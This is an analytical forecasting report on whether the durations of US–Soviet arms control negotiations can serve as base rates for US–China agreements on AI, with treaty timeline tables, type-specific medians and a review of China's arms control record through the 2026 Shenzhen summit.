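# Do US–Soviet negotiation timelines transfer to US–China agreements on AI?

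## The question and why forecasters ask it

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons from the late 1950s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The talks produced a direct line between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis, caps on long-range missiles and, in 1987, a treaty under which both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles. Some of these agreements took months and others took most of a decade. They are the best-known example of two hostile governments limiting a technology that could destroy them both.

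The United States and China are now rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments have agreed that its risks are worth discussing. Forecasters estimating the probability of a US–China agreement on AI, such as a binding one before 2030, have almost no history of such agreements to consult. US–Soviet negotiations are the obvious substitute because their dates are known and the United States was also a party to them. Whether their timelines are a useful guide to AI agreements depends on why those negotiations took as long as they did.

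By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking but had no binding limit on AI. In September they agreed to hold a government dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue. They also agreed to open an incident channel for warning each other of dangerous events. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next session. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

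### How a forecaster uses old cases

Suppose a family wants to know when its new kitchen will be ready. The contractor adds up the days for each step and promises three months. This is an inside view, a forecast that starts from the details of the case. The family could instead ask ten neighbours who hired similar firms. The neighbours' kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help predict it. If six of the ten were ready within five months, the base rate for finishing in that time is 60 per cent. A forecast that starts from this base rate rather than the contractor's plan is an outside view. The usual advice is to start with the outside view and then adjust for the details of the case, because a plan leaves out whatever nobody foresaw.

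Two of the ten neighbours, though, ran out of money and never finished. If the family asks only people with a working kitchen, it hears six out of eight, or 75 per cent, which answers a different question: how long a kitchen takes, given that someone completes it. A list of US–Soviet treaties has the same flaw, since talks that collapsed have no signing date. So a forecaster needs two quantities. One is the chance *p* that talks of a certain kind ever end in agreement. The other is *F(T)*, the share of successful talks that finish within *T* years. The forecast is their product:

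P(agreement within *T* years) = *p* × *F(T)*

For the kitchens, that is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A forecaster can use the durations of old treaties to help estimate *F*, but not *p*.

Even a carefully counted base rate misleads if the past negotiations were slow for a reason that doesn't apply to the new ones. If US–Soviet talks ran long because negotiators had to settle how to count and inspect missiles, talks on an AI cap will face a similar delay, possibly a worse one, but talks on a joint statement about AI will not. If the US–Soviet talks ran long because leaders changed or a war elsewhere soured relations, the same kind of delay could affect any talks between rivals.

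It is hard to find a past case with the right causes, because two cases can match in their parties, subject or type of commitment but rarely match in all three. The United States and China met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The parties in that case match, but the subject was nuclear weapons rather than AI. The long-running talks on state behavior in cyberspace are closer in subject but have mostly involved many more governments. The Washington–Moscow hotline did not involve China or AI, but it is the commitment most similar to the new incident channel.

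Type of commitment probably matters most for timing, since it fixes what the negotiators have to settle:

- A statement of principle is a joint or parallel political declaration with no limits, no checks and no legal force. Negotiators need only agree on words.
- An incident channel also needs people to answer it and some shared idea of what to report.
- A verified limit is a binding cap or ban with agreed means of checking compliance. Here negotiators must define the thing they are capping, and then each government must decide how much it will let the other see.

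The length of a timeline also depends on where it starts. Waiting time runs from the first serious proposal to the first formal session, and negotiating time runs from that session to signature or joint announcement. A government's refusal to meet extends the waiting time, while a dispute over inspections extends the negotiating time. A forecaster who knows only that a treaty "took seven years" cannot tell whether those years cover waiting, negotiating, or both.

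Critics of the Soviet comparison make four main points. First, China is a reluctant negotiator. It has consistently rejected three-way nuclear reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and the declaration it joined in Shenzhen in November pledges a dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Second, Washington and Moscow came to hold roughly comparable arsenals, whereas the United States and China may be unequal in AI, and a government that believes it is ahead has less reason to accept a cap. Third, AI lacks a unit as obvious as the missile silos that satellites could count. Fourth, AI changes within months, so a treaty that took years to negotiate might restrict something that nobody builds any more, but fast progress might also frighten governments into quick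 deals.

### Who uses the comparison and who rejects it

Commentators on the 2026 talks disagree less about whether the Cold War is relevant than about which parts of it to keep. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reject the arms control part most bluntly, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet often and share what they know about a short list of dangers, including models that help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models whose errors could wreck critical infrastructure. The experts would compare ways of testing models before release and keeping them under control afterwards. Each government would adopt a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard worthwhile, whatever the other does, and neither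 would give anything up in exchange for a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank.

One of their reasons is trust. They write that the dialogue might eventually include red lines and restrictions on releasing models, but only after a slow process of building confidence. Another is that bargaining would bring commercial rivalry into the talks. Almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them, and Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as a way of holding Chinese industry back. For the same reason, they want to keep US controls on chip exports off the agenda. They would pattern any shared understanding on the 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They say that the two governments negotiated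 the timing and setting of that announcement, and that each would have kept to the policy anyway.

Much of this is advice, which a forecaster has to separate from prediction. The recommendation that the parties "should not aim at a binding treaty, or even shared norms" is no evidence that they will fail to get one. The narrower predictive claim is that low trust limits what anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase of the talks. That matters a lot for a question about 2027 but rather little for one about 2036, especially as MacCarthy and Schonander do not rule out red lines later on.

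MacCarthy and Schonander are arguing against people who expect more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements on AI safety that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The comparison to arms control is MacCarthy and Schonander's, but it seems fair because both sides would accept limits. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, agrees that the dialogue will not be arms control, but he thinks it could still set up a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander judged that to be out of reach for now as well.

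The September incident channel fits both forecasts reasonably well. It is the kind of crisis tool Triolo had in mind, but MacCarthy and Schonander had also allowed for a promise to make contact in urgent situations. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Until they do, it is hard to tell which forecast was closer.

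Other writers draw on Cold War technical cooperation rather than treaties. Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argues that the two countries can do joint research, report incidents and test each other's methods for attacking models without having any laws in common, much as American and Soviet specialists worked together on nuclear safety. Two months before the Brookings piece, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, called US–Soviet cooperation "instructive", if "not completely analogous". They cited joint work on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data, and reasoned that American and Chinese experts could trade methods of red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it will help with.

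These examples are imperfect precedents because they come from arms control. Governments had a reason to cooperate on satellite monitoring, inspections and missile data because these were ways to check treaty limits they had agreed or hoped to agree soon. Governments lack that reason for a technical exchange when no treaty is in prospect. The US and China may have another, since neither government wants a terrorist group to build a pathogen with its models. But these examples are better evidence that rival experts can cooperate than of how soon they will. This objection applies less to Castro's example of nuclear safety, because each side benefits from preventing accidents even without a treaty.

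ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of short comments by China specialists, includes doubts about China specifically. One contributor reports critics' view that Beijing has a long history of dissembling, including in arms control, and will use AI talks to complain about export controls. The contributor concedes that this "may be true" and adds that verification is a problem for any agreement, but replies that the two countries did manage the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, so limited agreement on a specific issue is possible. This is right, but it rests on one statement of principle, which raises the odds of another such statement far more than the odds of a verified limit.

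Mark Esposito poses the most useful question for a forecaster in *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026), an Institute for Peace & Diplomacy essay he wrote in May after Trump and Xi met in Beijing. He asks whether the AI talks resemble early nuclear arms control, when tentative dialogue eventually led to treaties that both sides could verify, or the talks on cyber conduct, in which governments developed a shared vocabulary but never agreed on constraints. Esposito leaves the question open but leans towards pessimism about binding commitments in the near term. He writes that AI capabilities can't be counted as nuclear arsenals could, and that checking compliance is a problem of a different order. He also doubts that the two governments are discussing the same problem, since Washington talks about catastrophic misuse while Beijing's first concern is closing a gap in capability. When Bessent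 said that the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead", Esposito took it as a sign that the sides lacked the sense of shared vulnerability that binding deals need.

Nothing since May has settled the matter. A dialogue and an incident channel are more than the Beijing meeting produced, but states can have both without accepting any constraint, as Esposito says of the cyber talks. His point about counting also applies less to some agreements than to others. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Compliance with such a rule would still need checking, but the governments could write it without counting capabilities.

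Forecasters can use both of Esposito's histories, ordinarily by giving each a weight and averaging the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that talks like the nuclear ones reach a verified limit within ten years 50 per cent of the time, and talks like the cyber ones 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who gives the nuclear history a weight of 30 per cent gets a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 19 per cent. One who gives it 60 per cent gets 32 per cent from the same treaty dates.

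## Dating the US–Soviet agreements

A forecaster has to judge the weights in an average like that one, but can estimate *F(T)*, the speed of successful talks, mostly by counting how long past talks took. The treaty texts are public, and US government chronologies often give the day on which two delegations first met. But the count depends on which event is treated as the start. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took three weeks, five years or eight years by different start dates, and there is a reasonable case for each figure.

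### Five types of agreement

The agreements need sorting by type before anyone averages them. Five types cover most of the US–Soviet record:

- A statement of principle is a purely political declaration. Reagan and Gorbachev issued one in Geneva in November 1985, endorsing the idea of a 50 per cent cut in nuclear arms. It took two days of negotiation, according to *Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a chronology from the US Information Agency.
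- A communication channel is a line between governments, or a duty to use one. Incident channels are of this type. The 1963 Hotline linked Washington and Moscow, and the 1971 accidents agreement obliged each side to tell the other at once about an unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to war.
- A rule of conduct governs how forces behave near each other and leaves their numbers alone. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the two navies promised to avoid collisions and keep out of each other's formations.
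- A limit without inspection caps or bans something, but no foreign inspector visits to check. The Limited Test Ban Treaty belongs here, along with the two rounds of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I and SALT II) and the 2002 Moscow Treaty.
- A verified limit with inspection adds visits to the other side's territory. The examples are the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 and New START of 2010.

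SALT I and SALT II are also verified limits in the broad sense, because the two sides agreed to check them by national technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors. They belong in a separate category from the INF Treaty because letting inspectors in was a separate concession that took a long time to win.

The test ban is hard to classify because the final treaty needed no inspectors, yet most of the negotiating time went to arguments about them. For years, the negotiators sought an inspected ban on all nuclear tests. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* identifies verification as the central obstacle, as the Soviet Union refused more than three inspections a year and the United States would not accept fewer than seven. The deadlock ended when the negotiators left out underground tests. A forecaster who groups the treaty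 with others that need no inspectors will therefore overestimate how long such a limit takes to negotiate when neither side seeks more.

Some of the largest cuts fit none of the five types. On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw almost all of its tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons from deployment, and Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later. The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States reduced its deployed stockpile by about 5,000 warheads and the Soviet side by about 13,000, but says serious questions remain about what Russia actually did. Nobody negotiated a text, so there is no first session from which to measure a timeline. A table of treaties omits these reciprocal pledges, which makes restraint between rivals look slower than it sometimes was.

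### Choosing where the clock starts and stops

Up to four dates can be recorded for each agreement: the proposal, the first formal session, the signature and the entry into force. For SALT I, they are far apart. In January 1964 the United States suggested, at a multilateral disarmament committee in Geneva, that the two sides explore a verified freeze on strategic nuclear vehicles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Nothing came of it. On 21 January 1967 President Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose talks that would "curb the strategic arms race", as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Kosygin's reply the following month was cautious but willing. By July 1968 the governments had agreed to begin, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia then postponed the talks indefinitely.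 The delegations first met on 17 November 1969 in Helsinki, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed the resulting agreements on 26 May 1972.

SALT I took 30 months from the first session, 64 from Johnson's letter, and 100 from the 1964 suggestion. The 34 months between the letter and the first session were longer than the negotiations themselves. Johnson's letter seems the better date for the first serious proposal, because it went to the one government that had to accept and that government answered. This is a judgement, though, and 1964 is also a reasonable choice.

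The end date depends partly on US law. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The president can conclude an executive agreement without that vote, either on existing authority or with ordinary legislation from Congress. Both bind the United States under international law. The Hotline, the accidents agreement and Incidents at Sea were executive agreements that took effect on signature. SALT I included both kinds. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, by 88 votes to 2, while the companion Interim Agreement on offensive missiles was an executive agreement. Nixon's administration submitted both to Congress, and both entered into force on 3 October 1972, so the Interim Agreement was no quicker in practice.

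The durations below run to signature, with months rounded to the nearest whole number. "US–Russian" marks the two treaties that postdate the Soviet Union.

| Agreement | Type | Proposal | First formal session | Signature | Entry into force | Months, proposal to signature | Months, first session to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Communication channel | 18 Apr 1962 | 12 Dec 1962 (working paper) | 20 Jun 1963 | 20 Jun 1963 | 14 | 6 |
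| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Limit without inspection | 10 May 1955 | 31 Oct 1958 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 99 | 57 |
| Accidents agreement | Communication channel | – | 17 Nov 1969 (opening of SALT) | 30 Sep 1971 | 30 Sep 1971 | – | at most 22 |
| Incidents at Sea | Rule of conduct | Mar 1968 | Oct 1971 | May 1972 | On signature | 50 | 7 |
| SALT I with ABM Treaty | Limit without inspection | 21 Jan 1967 | 17 Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 64 | 30 |
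| SALT II | Limit without inspection | 26 May 1972 | Nov 1972 | 18 Jun 1979 | Never | 85 | 79 |
| INF Treaty | Verified limit with inspection | Late 1979 | 30 Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 Jun 1988 | about 96 | 72 |
| START I | Verified limit with inspection | 9 May 1982 | 29 Jun 1982 | 31 Jul 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 111 | 109 |
| Moscow Treaty (US–Russian) | Limit without inspection | – | After Jan 2001 | 24 May 2002 | 1 Jun 2003 | – | at most 16 |
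| New START (US–Russian) | Verified limit with inspection | – | 19 May 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | – | 11 |

Several of these dates involve a choice. The United States first proposed the Hotline in April 1962 as one item in a disarmament plan. After the Cuban missile crisis, it proposed the Hotline again on 12 December as a measure the two sides could adopt separately from the plan. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* gives both dates, and the December date is used here as the start because there was no opening session. The accidents agreement came from a working group under the SALT delegations. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* places the first exploratory discussions in the early SALT sessions, so the negotiations took at most 22 months.

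For the test ban, the start date is 31 October 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened a conference devoted to that subject. The Soviet proposal of May 1955 was part of a much wider disarmament plan. The three-week figure comes from counting from 15 July 1963, when the same three powers met in Moscow and agreed a text within ten days. The U.S. Department of State credits "the long years of discussion" with narrowing the disagreements beforehand, which is a good reason not to count from July 1963.

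The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says the negotiation then took only two sessions of nine days each because naval officers treated it as a practical matter. The agreement was signed 50 months after the US proposal.

This report dates the SALT II proposal to the day Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, because the Interim Agreement committed both sides to keep negotiating. FAS dates the new talks from that November. The INF Treaty began with NATO's decision in late 1979 to offer talks while preparing to deploy its own missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense dates preliminary discussions to the autumn of 1980, but the formal talks opened on 30 November 1981, according to the news chronology *Major developments in arms control talks*.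 Counting from the preliminary talks would add about 13 months to the negotiating time. Reagan announced START in a speech on 9 May 1982, and the Office of the Historian's *Preface* dates the start of the rounds to that June.

The Moscow Treaty is the least certain entry. George W. Bush took office in January 2001, so his negotiators cannot have spent more than 16 months on it, and they probably spent far fewer. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) describes his administration as usually preferring unilateral or ad hoc measures to formal treaties, and the treaty had no verification provisions of its own. But the treaty could also be seen as the end of a longer effort, since Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed on a framework for a START III treaty with a similar range of warheads in March 1997, 62 months before the Moscow Treaty was signed. The reference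 entry *New START* dates the start of that treaty's drafting to 19 May 2009.

### Medians by type

A median is more useful than a mean here because there are so few cases of each type that one very long negotiation would pull the mean upwards. From first session to signature, the two communication channels took 6 and 22 months, a median of 14, and the single rule of conduct took 7 months. The four limits without inspection have a median of 44 months, halfway between SALT I and the test ban. The uncertainty about whether the Moscow Treaty took 4 months or 16 does not affect this median, since the treaty is the shortest of the four either way. The three verified limits with inspection have a median of 72 months, which stays the same if SALT I and SALT II are added as verified limits in the broad sense.

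The median for all ten agreements is 26 months, which is not close to the median for any one type. It is too long for a channel and much too short for a weapons limit. Adding a few more minor notification agreements would lower it further without providing any new information about weapons limits.

The medians also depend on which cases are included and how they are dated. Without the two US–Russian treaties, the median rises from 44 months to 57 for limits without inspection, and from 72 to 91 for verified limits with inspection. If the remaining, older treaties are dated from when they were proposed, the medians rise to 85 and about 104 months. If the test ban is instead dated from July 1963 and the Moscow Treaty is included, the median for limits without inspection falls to at most 23 months.

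New START probably deserves less weight than its place in the table suggests. Its negotiators took 11 months partly because they could borrow from START I. The Arms Control Association describes New START's verification system as a combination of START I elements and new ones. The negotiators of the INF Treaty, the first of the three to have on-site inspection, had no such model and needed six years. Forecasts of a first agreement on a new subject should lean towards the INF figure, while forecasts of a renewal or extension could reasonably lean towards New START's.

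Interruptions also complicate the dating. Soviet negotiators protested the arrival of new American missiles in Europe by walking out of the INF talks on 23 November 1983 and, two weeks later, refusing to set a date for resuming START. Both sets of talks resumed on 12 March 1985. Counting from that day shortens the timeline to 33 months for the INF Treaty and 77 for START I, and lowers the median for verified limits with inspection from 72 months to 33. Forecasts should not do this, because nobody opening talks knows whether a walkout is coming.

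Nazarkin (2021), a Russian account of the period, says that all US–Soviet arms control negotiations stopped or were suspended in these years. This is true of the big talks on limits, but work on the Hotline continued. According to FAS, negotiations to add a fax link opened in Moscow in August 1983, continued in January and April 1984, when the INF and START delegations were not meeting, and ended with a signature on 17 July 1984. They took 11 months, close to the median for channels. One case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that hostile relations delay a communication channel less than they delay a cap, perhaps because a crisis line is more useful when relations are bad.

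Once leaders have agreed on the main numbers, a treaty may be signed within a year or take nearly five, and the difference seems to depend on how much of the detail already exists in an earlier treaty. In November 1974, two years into SALT II, Ford and Brezhnev settled on equal totals for missiles and bombers. The treaty followed 55 months later, after long disputes about cruise missiles and about whether one Soviet bomber should count. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each, and START I followed 58 months later with the same two figures. Bush and Yeltsin agreed on a framework for START II in June 1992 and signed the treaty less than seven months later, in January 1993. They were building on START I, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

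### Signed treaties that never took effect

Of the seven treaties and accords on nuclear missiles and warheads that Washington and Moscow signed between 1972 and 2010, counting SALT I as one, five took effect. The exceptions were SALT II and START II. Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never took it up again. The Senate approved START II in 1996, but the Russian parliament made its own approval conditional on further US ratifications that never came, and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 ended any chance of START II taking effect.

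A forecaster should count SALT II as a success after 79 months if the question is about a signed agreement, but as a failure if it is about a binding limit in force, since the treaty never entered into force. Both governments still said they would abide by it, and the United States officially did so until 1986, while accusing the Soviet Union of violations. A forecaster asked whether the two sides restrained themselves would have to look at their arsenals.

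Even successful ratification can be slow. The test ban took 2 months from signature to entry into force, the INF Treaty 6 and New START 10. START I took 40 because the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and those countries had to be brought into the agreement. The median time from first session to entry into force is 47 months for limits without inspection, counting SALT II as never entering into force, and 78 months for verified limits with inspection. These medians are only slightly longer than those to signature, so ratification usually adds months rather than years, but it carries a risk of losing the agreement altogether.

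### Talks that failed

Three failed negotiations belong in any count of attempts to limit weapons.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union abstained when the United Nations commission voted on it that December, and the Baruch Plan never took effect. The negotiations lasted about six months if that vote is counted as their end.

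Talks on anti-satellite weapons opened in Helsinki in June 1978, as NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* reported at the time. On 17 May 1979 the US Secretary of State told the Soviet ambassador that the current round was making progress and that the delegations had started on a joint draft, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. The Secretary hoped to have something ready for that summer's summit, but the talks ended that year, after about 12 months, with nothing signed.

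The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also held talks from 1977 to 1980 on a comprehensive test ban, which would have covered the underground tests that the 1963 treaty still allowed. The talks stopped after roughly 36 months. The Office of the Historian explains that Carter's arms control efforts outside SALT lost importance as détente faltered and the crises in Iran and Afghanistan occupied him.

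Adding these three to the seven limits in the table gives ten attempts. Suppose the question is whether talks on a limit will end in a signature within five years of the first session. Four of the seven successful talks did: New START, the Moscow Treaty, SALT I and the test ban. A forecaster who looks only at signed treaties gets 4/7, or 57 per cent. If the three failures count as final, then *p*, the chance that talks ever succeed, is 7/10, and the forecast is

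0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. The median also rises. Among the seven treaties it is 57 months. Among all ten attempts, with the failures placed at the end as never finishing, it is about 76.

There is another way to treat a failure, which is to call it an unfinished duration. The anti-satellite talks had gone 12 months without an agreement when they stopped, and this is evidence that such talks can take more than 12 months, but not that they could never have succeeded. Statisticians call an observation like this censored. The usual method for handling it, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works out the share of talks still unfinished after *t* months by multiplying together a term for each time at which some talks succeeded:

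share unfinished at *t* = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) for all successes up to *t*

Here *d* is the number of talks that succeeded at that moment and *n* is the number still running just before it. The Baruch Plan leaves the count at 6 months, so nine attempts are still running when New START succeeds at 11, and 8/9 of them remain. The anti-satellite talks leave at 12. The Moscow Treaty, placed at its ceiling of 16 months, succeeds out of seven, SALT I succeeds at 30 out of six, the test ban talks of the 1970s leave at 36, and the 1963 treaty succeeds at 57 out of four:

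8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4 ≈ 0.48

About 52 per cent of talks would then reach a signature within five years, and the median is back at 57 months.

The gap between 40 and 52 per cent arises because Kaplan–Meier treats the abandoned talks as if they would have had the same prospects as the others, had they continued. This is generous, because governments tend to abandon talks that are going badly. But talks that fail sometimes revive. A list compiled in 1984 would have counted the INF talks as a failure after 24 months. The Trump administration sought a short extension of New START in the second half of 2020 and got no agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service, yet by 3 February 2021 a new US administration and Russia had agreed to extend it by five years. For a question with a deadline a few years away, 40 per cent is probably the better starting point, since talks that collapse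 rarely have time to revive. Treating talks as censored, as Kaplan–Meier does, is right for those still going on, because their outcome is not yet known.

Neither figure is precise. The count of three failures is almost certainly too low, because obscure failures are the hardest to find. The 1958 conference of experts on surprise attack recessed without a result, and counting it as an attempted limit, which is debatable, would lower the 40 per cent to 36. The attempts were also not independent. The collapse of détente around 1980 helped to end the comprehensive test ban talks and stopped the ratification of SALT II, and the dispute over missiles in Europe interrupted the INF and START talks within weeks of each other. Ten connected attempts provide less information than ten independent ones, so the true rate could easily be 25 or 60 per cent.

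The talks discussed so far all began. Where the sources date both a proposal and the start of negotiations, the median wait between them is about 24 months, but some proposals never lead to negotiations. Clinton and Yeltsin intended the START III negotiations to begin once START II entered into force, which it never did, so the negotiations never began. A forecaster who measures from the first session can leave START III out, but one who measures from the proposal has to count it as another failure.

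## Judging whether China will negotiate

The 40 per cent figure is the chance of a signed limit within five years of two delegations' first meeting. With China, arranging that meeting may take longer than the negotiations that follow. The United States and the Soviet Union usually began talks about two years after a serious proposal. The United States began pressing for three-way nuclear arms control with China and Russia in the spring of 2019, and seven and a half years later such talks had not begun.

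The later talks open, the less time they have to produce an agreement before a forecasting question closes. Of the ten attempts at a limit counted earlier, four reached a signature within 60 months of the first session, three within 36 and one within 12. So for a question that closes in five years, the chance of a signature is 40 per cent if talks open today, 30 per cent if they open in two years and 10 per cent if they open in four. These figures assume that talks open, so the forecaster has to multiply them by the chance that they do.

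The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised a crude rule for waits of unknown length. If a wait has already lasted *t* years, and the forecaster knows nothing else about it, the chance that it ends within the next *k* years is

*k* / (*t* + *k*)

After a wait of 7.5 years, the chance that talks start within the next 5 is 5/12.5, or 40 per cent. Even if any such talks started tomorrow, the chance of a signed three-way nuclear limit within five years would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Spreading the starts over the five years lowers it to roughly 9 per cent, because talks that start late have less time to reach agreement. But forecasters also know how China has answered earlier proposals.

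### China's record from 1963 to 2026

On 31 July 1963, six days after American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Chinese government denounced it as a fraud. China had not yet tested a bomb, and joining would have barred it from testing one in the atmosphere while the other three kept their arsenals. China called instead for a world conference to prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons. It exploded its first device on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. Nobody could check that promise, and a country with a handful of bombs gave up very little by making it. China never signed the 1963 treaty, though it stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980.

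The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and China acceded nearly 24 years later, in March 1992. The treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states and does not limit the size of their arsenals, so joining did not require China to give up any warheads.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty placed greater demands on China, whose diplomats negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 and signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. They fought hard over on-site inspections and helped to win a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each one. China carried out its last announced nuclear test two months before signing. It had conducted 45 in total, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty and it is not in force, so inspectors do not yet have the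 right to visit.

In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that the United States and China would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. This was only a statement of principle, since a crew can retarget a missile in minutes and outsiders would not know.

An agreement from the year before gets less attention but is probably more useful to a forecaster, because in it China accepted a limit verified by inspection. In April 1997 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to cap troops and heavy weapons within 100 kilometres of the old Sino-Soviet border, with data exchanges and inspections. The talks had begun with the Soviet Union in 1989, so they took more than seven years, a little longer than the 72-month median for US–Soviet and US–Russian limits verified by inspection.

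Forecasters usually have in mind China's refusals in 2019 and 2020, when the first Trump administration wanted a three-way deal with Russia and China to succeed New START. China's foreign ministry ruled this out in May 2019 and repeatedly afterwards. In June 2020 the US envoy, Marshall Billingslea, met Russian negotiators in Vienna and posted a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them, although Beijing had never agreed to come. The following month Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. That would have meant going from about 5,800 warheads to about 320, according to that year's estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

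Two-way talks got slightly further. After Biden and Xi spoke by video in November 2021, the White House said they had agreed to look at beginning discussions on strategic stability, meaning a balance in which neither side has reason to strike first. Officials met for arms control consultations 24 months later, on 6 November 2023. That wait happens to match the US–Soviet median, but it led to only one meeting, with no agenda for arms limits. In July 2024 Beijing suspended the talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension did not stop all nuclear diplomacy, since Biden and Xi reached the Lima statement that November.

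New START, the last nuclear arms pact between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now caps either country's arsenal or China's, the third largest. Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

### The Shenzhen summit

Two weeks before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China would not confirm that the summit was happening. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that China was "in communication with relevant parties", according to Global Times' *China in communication with relevant parties regarding a meeting* (2026). During the visit, Trump pressed for three-way arms control talks. On 15 October, the Chinese embassy in Washington told reporters that arms control consultations were possible if the US created the conditions for them, above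 all by respecting China's key interests, according to Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of the three countries had sat down together. Their joint text, which the Chinese government released as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has a short preamble and four points. The leaders committed themselves to:

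- reforming the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges;
- increasing the production and supply of refined petroleum products;
- the principle that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction";
- the view that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", together with "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

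Only the last point concerns arms control, and the promise of a dialogue was the new part of it. Reagan and Gorbachev had used the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and China had endorsed it in January 2022 with the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the Arms Control Association noted.

The three leaders' text sets no limit on any weapon and does not specify when or where the dialogue will take place or who will attend. It contains nothing on a successor to New START, no-first-use, AI, or the wars in Ukraine and Iran. By the standard used for the older agreements, it is a statement of principle. It came about two months after Trump raised three-way talks with Xi, which is an ordinary speed for such a statement.

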